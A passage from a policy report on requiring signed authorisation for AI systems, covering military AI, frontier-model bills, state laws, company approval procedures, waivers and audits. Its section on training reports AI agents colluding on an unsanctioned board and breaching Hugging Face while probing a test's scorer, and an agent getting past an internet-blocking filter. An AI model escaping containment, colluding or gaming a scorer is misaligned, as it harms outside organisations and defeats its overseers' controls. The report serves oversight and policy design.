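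The Government Accountability Office is part of the legislative branch, so a president can't dismiss its head. It has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. But a 2011 intelligence community directive generally denies the office information for reviews of core intelligence work, including "analytical techniques". An agency could easily describe an AI program that ranks targets as an analytical technique. Congress could give the office an explicit right to examine any AI system that needs written authorisation, whichever agency uses it.

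Deeks suggests **a dedicated oversight board**, among other measures, and Patel, writing from a civil-liberties perspective, considers this kind of independent review critical. A possible model is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch whose five members have access to classified information. In 2014 it reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. A majority concluded that the programme lacked a proper legal basis and had not made a concrete difference in any counterterrorism investigation the board examined. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

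An AI board would need a wider remit and engineers who could test systems in secure laboratories. It would also need protection against the president removing its members. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without enough members to start new work. Placing an AI board in the legislative branch, beside the Government Accountability Office, would avoid that danger, although agencies might then resist giving it access.

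Allies have unusual influence because the United States often needs their bases, data or troops. Deeks argues that they are likely to see some of the tools the US military uses and can withhold cooperation if they object. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them illegal. The US secretary of state denied the report. An ally that objected to an AI targeting system could do the same, but it would have no duty to tell Congress why and might have promised not to disclose the reason.

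Whistleblowers may be the only people who know that a system's real performance doesn't match the document an official signed. An intelligence employee can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass the concern to the intelligence committees.

The process depends heavily on the agency head forwarding the complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice, and the committees received it only after public pressure, about a month after the inspector general's decision. An employee may go to the committees directly, but must first ask the agency head how to do so securely, which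 gives an unwilling agency another chance to delay. The Senate's intelligence bill has a section on providing those instructions promptly.

The definition of an urgent concern includes serious deficiencies in an intelligence activity but excludes differences of opinion about public policy, which may be a further obstacle for someone who reports an inaccurate model. If an engineer reported that a program was wrong 4% of the time, officials might reply that 4% was an acceptable policy choice. That reply would be harder to make if a signed authorisation limited the error rate to 1%, because the engineer could show that the agency was breaking its own terms. The statute could define any such breach as an urgent concern.

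## Applying the requirement to private developers and to training

A private company has no superiors in government who could sign an authorisation for its AI systems, and neither the United States nor the European Union requires it to get government approval before it trains or releases a frontier model. A few American bills would require this approval, but most of the 2026 proposals would instead require companies to publish their safety plans and hire auditors.

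### Bills that would require permission

Three U.S. bills have proposed government review before a company's AI reaches users. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

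| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, if the model is general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or cyber | An under secretary of commerce | The company's results on a test that the government designs | Up to $1 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |
| S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The Department of Energy runs the tests, but has no express power to fail a model | Code, training data, model weights and other material on request | At least $1 million a day |
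| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "Advanced" AI, as a new department defines it | The secretary of that department | Inspection of the model and of the company's facilities | Up to 20 years in prison for some violators, and loss of authorisation |

Under S. 5616, a company that wanted to release a covered model would run the government's test and send the results and a written notice to a new review office. The under secretary could then review the model within 90 days. If the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that were not sufficiently mitigated, the under secretary could prohibit its release but would have to explain why. The company could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary, each of which could take another 90 days.

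The bill does not require a company to wait for a decision before releasing a model. It bans release only if the under secretary has already prohibited the model, so a company could release a model the day after sending its notice unless separate regulations set a timetable. The under secretary could also decline to review a model without giving a reason. To make permission a real requirement, the bill would have to bar release until the office has approved the model in writing.

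Another problem is that the definition of a covered model includes only models that are "accessible to users in the United States", and users cannot access a new model until the company releases it. A court would probably read the definition to cover models the company plans to release, but the bill should include them explicitly.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing. A company could not release a model unless it took part in the Department of Energy's testing programme and handed over what the department asked for. But the bill doesn't require the model to pass the tests, so a company could apparently still release one that did badly. The department would know the results, however, and would have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

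Only the Sanders-Casar bill would require permission to develop a model as well as to release one. It would permanently ban superintelligence and require authorisation for companies working on less capable but still "advanced" models. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the secretary could adjust the definition of "advanced" as the technology changed. That would keep the law up to date but let one political appointee decide which companies need permission.

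Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework rather than a bill, comes closest to requiring sign-off by named people. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Each company would also need a charter, and Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth at least $1 billion. A charter would last ten years, far longer than any current model, so the quarterly certifications would do more to hold someone accountable for a particular decision. The certifications should state facts that a prosecutor could check, such as the date and result of a test, because it is hard to prove that an executive lied by calling a model "safe".

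### Disclosure, audits and emergency orders

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent verification. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes this approach as procedural, because companies would have to show that they had identified and managed the risks but would not need government approval first. The forum questioned whether transparency would be enough when the risks are hard to anticipate. A safety group thought the draft did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

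The narrower U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the same two sponsors, keeps that approach. Its July text has different duties for companies of different sizes:

- Any company that has trained a frontier model must publish a report on each new model no later than the day of release.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework. An independent auditor checks each year whether it has done so.
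- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a verifier that holds a government licence. The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

The bill bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This differs from requiring a licence because the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Commerce Department no grounds for refusing it.

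The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, much as Deeks would have the president do for military AI. The verifier's lead partner signs the report and the auditor signs too, but no company executive has to sign anything. If a model later caused a disaster, its makers could point out that they had met the law's requirements and that someone else had certified their work. A drafter could fix this by requiring the chief executive to sign a response to each report before the company carries on.

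The bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing and send the order to four congressional committees within three days. This is nearly the reverse of an authorisation requirement, because the bill requires a signature to stop a company's work rather than to start it.

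A company has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. The order lapses after 45 days, so if both used all their time, the secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order. After that, the secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the November elections and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI helps to build its successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November three other representatives published an outline of a bipartisan SAFE AI Act. The act would also combine safety frameworks and incident reports with emergency powers, and it would let states pass stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer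 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Anthropic's proposals changed during the year. According to Quartz, in June it asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. It suggested covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. By early November it had privately sent members of Congress a draft bill that would give the government a much narrower power. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington,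 according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which asks for more than the draft bill. He would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The essay outlines principles, so it is unclear whether Anthropic will put this wider power into its bill.

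The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. The president signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government access to models before release, but it doesn't require them to do so or to wait for an answer.

All of the bills face a president who opposes binding AI rules. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, and an AI bill might well find the 60 votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. But Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He thinks majorities of that size are more likely for popular measures such as incident reports than for strong limits on development.

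### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold for the largest general-purpose models, or of learning that a model will meet it. A company usually knows the planned size of a training run before it starts, so the Commission can learn of a model long before its release. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they put the model on the market.

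Companies must submit the notice and the report, but they do not need the Commission to approve a model in advance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

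New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version its legislature first passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

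AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as providing oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of the laws requires a state official to approve a model before a company trains, uses or releases it.

### Approval inside companies

Without a government approver, company managers make the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both published approval procedures in 2025, which they could rewrite.

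| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group | The teams that write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board sees | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | The board and a separate trust receive the decision and the reports behind it |
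| Training | Extra safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level | The officer approves relevant training decisions |

Anthropic's second decision-maker is useful because that officer's job is to apply the policy, whereas a chief executive also has to think about sales. But both officers work for the company, and neither procedure gives an outsider the power to refuse. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, listed in the table, exists to represent the public benefit and can choose some of Anthropic's directors.

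Both companies have since changed their procedures. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 with one based on regular risk reports. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, and by November it had added its safety review for internal use. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work.

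In September six technology companies, including both of these developers, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could tighten its approval rules after one incident and relax them a year later to catch up with a rival.

California's law and the FRONTIER Act both require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. Neither specifies who must decide. A modest amendment could turn this disclosure requirement into an authorisation requirement. Developers would have to name one senior decision-maker in the framework, obtain that person's signature before training, internal use or release, and send the signed document to the board. A false statement in the document could then carry a personal penalty.

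### Why training is the hard stage

An official can read test results before approving a finished model, but has none to read when approving its training. At that stage, the company knows how large the model will be, what data it will be trained on and how well the company's computers are protected. It can estimate the model's general performance from smaller models, but it can't reliably predict whether the finished model will find new software flaws or try to get around its restrictions.

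In the pretraining stage, a model learns to predict text and other data. In the reinforcement learning stage, it often works as an agent that can run programs, so it can act on other computers while its developer is still building it. A rule about release offers the least protection at this stage.

The clearest example is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

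Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to its incident report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so it gives little protection if the company isn't monitoring its systems. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report the attack, ten days after it ended.

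S. 5616 would not have required approval for the test, because it defines deployment as giving people outside the developer access to a model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but only through periodic reports and emergency orders. The threshold for those orders is high. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading companies has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A secretary could still act on the risk of such harm, but would have to show that the harm was imminent.

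Anthropic had similar failures. In July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A rule that exempted testing on the assumption that it was harmless would not have covered these breaches either.

OpenAI's response suggests that one approval at the start of a training run would not be enough either. It paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused training and most other use of its top models after an incident on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to block internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had presumably reviewed its safeguards carefully before restarting in August, yet it found another weakness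 within about three weeks.

These incidents are a reason to approve the conditions of a training run rather than a model that does not exist yet. The approver could ask for different evidence at each stage.

| Before | What the company can show | What the approver should require |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The planned size, the data and the security of its computers | Protection against theft, and a schedule of tests during training |
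| Reinforcement learning or a test with agents | How the pretrained model performs, and the result of an attempt to break out of the test environment | Live monitoring, and a named person who can stop the run |
| Internal use | Results for a nearly finished model | Limits on which systems the model can reach |
| Release | Full test results and the record of internal use | Safeguards against misuse by customers |

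The second row matters most for the 2026 incidents. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, so it would probably have confidently confirmed this on a form. Before the manager signs, someone other than the team running the test should have to try to get a message out of the test environment. The approval should also lapse automatically if an agent escapes or shows a dangerous ability the plan did not allow for, so that the run cannot continue until somebody signs again.

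A government regulator could license the training facility and its monitoring, and let a company executive sign for individual runs. Biological safety rules similarly set conditions for a laboratory instead of for each experiment. The regulator could approve only the runs that the company expects to pass an agreed capability limit. A model could still pass that limit without the regulator's approval if it became more capable than expected or hid an ability during testing, but checks during the run would at least reduce this risk.

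Internal use needs its own rule because a company may use a new model to build the next one. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could do this work, with an exception for safety research. A qualified agency could extend the waiting period. This would give people time to study the model before it influenced its successor, even if the company never planned to release either.

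### Arguments about delay, competition and regulators

How much a review sets a developer back depends on which stage the rule covers. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day review would equal between a quarter and a half of that lead. But if the review applies only to release, the company can train its next model while it waits. Each release then comes 90 days later than it otherwise would have, but the delay does not grow from one release to the next.

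A wait before a model can help build its successor is different because the delays can add up. If each generation takes 180 days and the wait adds 90, a company will produce about four generations in three years instead of six. The real effect would be smaller, since staff and older models could keep working during the wait. Supporters see this slowdown as the purpose of the rule, while opponents say it gives China time to catch up. Amodei therefore combines the wait with tighter controls on chip exports, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he still rejects a full pause. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

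Frequent releases create a more practical problem. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If each had needed a separate 90-day review, none would have been available by the end of November. A regulator could avoid this by reviewing the most capable version first, then allowing the others to be released unless their test results were worse.

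Approval rules can also protect established companies from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that rules for the frontier let companies with large legal teams write the terms and keep everyone else out. Anthropic's private draft bill shows why people worry about this, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that critics have accused the company of regulatory capture. Size thresholds answer part of the objection, because a start-up that spends less than $1 billion on AI would be exempt from most of the FRONTIER Act. They don't help a company that has just crossed the threshold and has to pay for audits that its larger rivals can easily afford. Congress could phase in the duties and publish any bill text that a company had supplied.

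Capture can also happen through auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses and pays its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to keep the developer happy. The bill requires licences and conflict-of-interest rules, but it also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so a verifier would mainly fear losing its licence. Verifiers would be more independent if the government assigned them and collected the fees.

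Le Pogam also objects that Amodei never explains who would restrain the officials with power to stop a model. Recent events make this a serious concern. The government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after a dispute with the company over military uses of Claude. The American Action Forum reports that the government also used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and that Anthropic withdrew both from everyone to avoid breaking the order. An administration could use a licensing power to punish a company it disliked. Requiring written reasons, a deadline and quick court review would make that harder. The FRONTIER Act also makes its emergency procedure the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

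Critics also doubt that officials know enough about AI to judge a model. S. 5616 would have given its review office $50 million and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay. If half of them spent 220 days a year on reviews, and each model needed five reviews of 78 person-days each, the length of the DeepMind review, the office could handle about 14 models a year. That might be enough for a handful of leading developers, but not if each released a new model every few weeks. Recruiting people with the right skills would be harder than finding enough staff time. Embedding outside evaluators in the companies, as Amodei proposes, would help officials see problems that a written report leaves out.

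Officials might also turn the industry's existing habits into the legal standard. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a regulator that modelled its rules on the best current company would approve systems that were still too dangerous. The regulator should set its own limits before it sees what companies can meet.

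### Trade secrets and classified test results

A company's reviewer needs to see details that rivals would want, such as how the company trained its model and which safeguards failed. The FRONTIER Act lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed, explain why, keep the original for five years and send the government a full copy. Verifiers can see everything they reasonably need, though a developer may impose narrowly tailored security rules on them. If the Commerce Department or an attorney general thinks a company has cut too much from a verifier's published report, the department must review the cuts within 30 days.

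Two clauses in the bill need work. One gives the government only a redacted copy of the annual audit report, while another requires the company to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, but not the unredacted documents that companies send under its disclosure rules. Existing law protects many trade secrets, so these documents would not automatically become public, but a company might hand over less if it expected to fight a request for each one.

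The government also has to pass information to the company. If government scientists find that a model helps with a step in building a nuclear weapon, the company needs to know which answers were dangerous, but the explanation might itself be secret. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration have shown one way around this. The agency tested Claude in a secure setting, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's engineers could use. Anthropic built a filter from the list without needing the full results.

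S. 5616 would have required officials to explain a refusal but had no procedure for secret evidence. The FRONTIER Act has a more serious problem, because it lets the commerce secretary put secrets in a classified annex for Congress but requires the secretary to hand over "all information on which the Secretary relied" at a company's hearing. If that evidence were classified and the company's lawyers had no clearances, the secretary would have to break the secrecy rules or risk losing the order. The bill could instead let cleared lawyers and engineers see the evidence on the company's behalf, and require an unclassified summary with enough detail for the developer to fix the fault.

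## Limiting exceptions and enforcing the requirement

Officials can usually use an AI system without written approval and still stay within the law. They can declare an emergency, obtain a waiver, classify the system as exempt, interpret a vague standard loosely, or run the activity under a different law. Some of these routes are necessary, since a rule without exceptions could leave troops defenceless while they waited for a signature. But drafters have to keep each route narrow and ensure that anyone who uses it leaves a record.

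### Emergencies and waivers

An emergency can justify letting a different official sign or finishing the file afterwards, but not years of use without a review. Two of the 2026 Senate bills contain waivers for urgent situations, and neither waiver has a firm time limit.

Slotkin's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4113, lets the defence secretary waive only its limits on autonomous weapons. The secretary cannot waive its bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to track people in the United States without an individual legal basis. To grant a waiver, the secretary must personally certify that "extraordinary circumstances" require it and that the weapon meets the bill's error-rate test. Each waiver covers one system for up to a year.

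The secretary may then renew the waiver for up to a year at a time, and the bill doesn't cap the number of renewals. A weapon that received its first waiver in March 2027 could still be in use under its ninth renewal in February 2037. Renewal seems to require a new certification, but the bill's five-day notice rule doesn't mention renewals, so the committees might hear of a renewal without receiving new test results.

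A drafter could allow one renewal, based on new tests, and require a vote of Congress for anything longer. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict goes further, arguing that when AI could kill civilians with little human intervention, Congress should vote to allow a system instead of relying on waivers. That would be safer, but a vote takes too long in an emergency, so there is a case for letting the secretary act alone at first.

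Coons and Reed's U.S. Senate bill has a much looser waiver. Before the Pentagon fields a system, its lawyers must update their review of whether troops can use it lawfully. The research under secretary "may temporarily waive" this update "for longer than one year" if the department is deploying the system "in response to real-world conflict or for compelling national interest". The drafters presumably meant "no longer than one year". As written, the clause sets no maximum, so a waiver could outlast the three-year verification it belongs to.

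The conditions are weak too. The United States was at war with Iran in 2026 and, according to Responsible Statecraft, used AI targeting tools to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An official could have cited "real-world conflict" for almost any system sent to that war. The under secretary would still have to verify that troops could use the system in accordance with the law of war, but wouldn't need an up-to-date review by the department's lawyers. The under secretary also grants the waiver, and the bill doesn't require a separate notice to Congress.

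A better clause would still let the department deploy the system based on the preliminary legal review, but would give the lawyers 30 days to finish the update and end the waiver if they didn't. Any emergency approval should also lapse within weeks, and officials should not be able to restart it on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act already applies that second rule to emergency orders against private developers.

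### Exempt categories

A waiver needs a signature, but staff can exempt a system just by deciding that it belongs in an exempt category. Coons and Reed's bill has ten such categories. Systems in these categories are exempt from the bill's reviews, testing duties and general requirement for human monitoring. The bill's prohibitions still apply to them, including the one on lethal force without appropriate human judgement.

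Exempting unguided munitions, manually steered munitions, and unexploded ordnance is harmless, because none of them involves AI choosing a target. Other exemptions could cover more than the sponsors intended.

| Exempt category | What it might let through |
|---|---|
| Supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks and target only objects | A drone that destroys missile launchers deep in enemy territory before they fire |
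| Cyber capabilities "reasonably judged to be non-lethal" | A program that shuts down a power grid, if officials ignore deaths in hospitals |
| Unarmed platforms | A drone that finds targets for other weapons |
| Mines | A sea mine that uses AI to choose which ships to attack |

The first row is broader than the matching exemption in Directive 3000.09, which covers only the defence of bases and crewed vehicles. The bill keeps the rest of the directive's wording but drops that limit, and restoring it would exclude the drone from the exemption.

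The cyber exemption is narrower than the directive's, which covers every cyber capability. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. That justifies an exemption only if those policies require comparable approval. A statute could name the other policy and end the exemption if the department weakened that policy.

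Exemptions also make it hard for outsiders to interpret a lack of reviews. When the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review, Breaking Defense pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for every weapon that did. A public count of exemptions and waivers would have shown which was true.

### The dispute over "appropriate" human judgement

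Slotkin's bill forbids autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, told Responsible Statecraft that failing to define "appropriate" created a "loophole that's likely to render the proposed legislation meaningless". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the exceptions in the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills "very strict", because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation for using them.

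Klare and González may both be right, since they are judging different parts of the bill. Klare is describing the waiver, which is fairly strict, and González is describing the rule it sets aside. If a secretary decides that a quick glance from an operator is an "appropriate" level of judgement, the weapon complies with the rule without a waiver, and the secretary avoids the certification, the error-rate test, the notice to Congress and the one-year limit. A strict waiver therefore gives the department a reason to read the rule loosely. Klare conceded that a determined department would find a way around Congress.

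The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained to the armed services committees in June that the phrase is undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. ARI and two other groups asked for a law requiring an operator to approve each target, with enough time and information "to exercise genuine judgment".

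Slotkin's bill partly deals with the problem of the directive being rewritten. It requires other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so a later, looser version would not change the law. However, the 2023 text contains exemptions and a waiver for urgent military need, and an official who used them could argue that the weapon was still consistent with the directive.

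Some flexibility may be justified. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while a headquarters planning an air strike may have days, so a single definition of "appropriate" would fit both badly. The law could instead require the approving official to define the term in writing for each system, stating what the operator must see and how much time the operator must have.

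Suppose the official sets a minimum of three minutes per target. One officer working an eight-hour shift has 4.8 minutes for each of 100 recommendations, but only 1.6 minutes for each of 300. If an update tripled the system's output from 100 to 300, the unit would have to add officers or get a new approval, whereas a requirement that used only the word "appropriate" would let it continue without doing either.

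### Moving an activity under another law

The covert action statute excludes traditional military activities. Congress had a good reason for this, since a president can't sign a finding for every scouting mission before a battle. But the exclusion means the approval rules can depend on who runs an operation and whether the government intends to acknowledge it.

Suppose the CIA and the military use the same AI program, with the same error rate, to choose targets for secret drone strikes abroad. The president must sign a finding if the CIA runs the strikes and the government plans to deny them, but not if the military runs similar strikes in an acknowledged war.

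Congress has sometimes moved the boundary itself, as it did in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, which classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. The defence department must tell the defence committees about sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours, but it can do so after the operation, and the president doesn't have to sign anything.

Deeks suggests separate AI statutes for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which would create another boundary of this kind. The two statutes could reflect each agency's work and still share one definition of a high-risk system. They should also provide that the stricter statute applies when both could apply, and that an approval does not transfer when a system moves to another agency.

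### Waivers in two executive rules

Two sets of executive rules show how the government has managed waivers for AI in practice. President Biden's White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* in 2024. In April 2025, under President Trump, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, mainly for civilian uses. Both require agencies to follow minimum practices, such as testing and a written impact assessment, before using high-impact AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

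| | 2024 framework | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who may waive a practice | The agency's chief AI officer, without delegation | The same |
| Written reason | The practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or gravely damage national security | The practice would increase risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations |
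| Duration | Up to one year, renewable | No fixed end, but the officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid |
| Report | Agency leadership at once, and the department head and national security adviser within three days | The budget office within 30 days |
| What the public learns | The total number of waivers and how many are active | A summary of each waiver and its justification |
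| Status | Almost certainly rescinded in June 2026 | In force |

The framework was stricter than most of the 2026 bills on two points. Agencies had to show in an impact assessment that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and they were not supposed to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Waivers applied only to the framework's minimum practices, not to its list of prohibited uses. Directive 3000.09 continued to govern autonomous weapons.

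Nobody outside the executive branch had a say in these waivers. The American Civil Liberties Union complained that national security agencies could "police themselves", according to SecurityWeek's *New Rules for US National Security Agencies Balance AI's Promise*.

The framework lasted less than two years. In June 2026, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden memorandum that the framework existed to carry out, along with "associated guidance", though it didn't name the framework itself. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that the old policy had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military too dependent on single vendors. EPIC, a privacy group, replied in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum "pays lip service" to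 constitutional rights.

NSPM-11 ordered officials to issue a replacement governance policy within 90 days, by 3 September, and to keep it as consistent as appropriate with rules such as M-25-21. Drafters should check the replacement's waiver clause before citing the 2024 clause as current practice. Whatever the replacement contains, the strongest argument for putting waiver rules in a statute is that a president was able to remove a detailed set of safeguards with one signature.

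### What audits found

The 2025 memorandum requires agencies to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using the AI. It exempts intelligence agencies from these practices, as well as pilots of "limited scale and duration" that the chief AI officer certifies.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on what 28 agencies did. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every AI use that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact AI use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updated inventories.

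Some agencies changed a system's classification or status instead. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four uses back to "pre-deployment" or retired them. Each of these decisions removed the duty to comply, though they may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights.

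By contrast, agencies used almost no waivers. FedScoop identified one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. Perhaps few agencies needed waivers, or perhaps they avoided them because a waiver requires a written reason, a report and a public summary, while a missed deadline requires none of these.

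The memorandum does make relabelling visible in some cases. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, and an official who disagrees must write down why. The agency must then publish a summary of the decision, or state that it has made no such decisions and granted no waivers. The Veterans Affairs inspector general's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* page states in one sentence that the office has done neither. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to report on their waivers. A statute could easily copy these requirements, and a false claim to have no waivers would be easy to disprove.

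The most detailed audit is *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general. A 2014 departmental rule requires a senior official to authorise each computer system before it goes into operation. This is a limited written authorisation requirement, aimed at security. The inspector general found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses (89%) had started without this authorisation.

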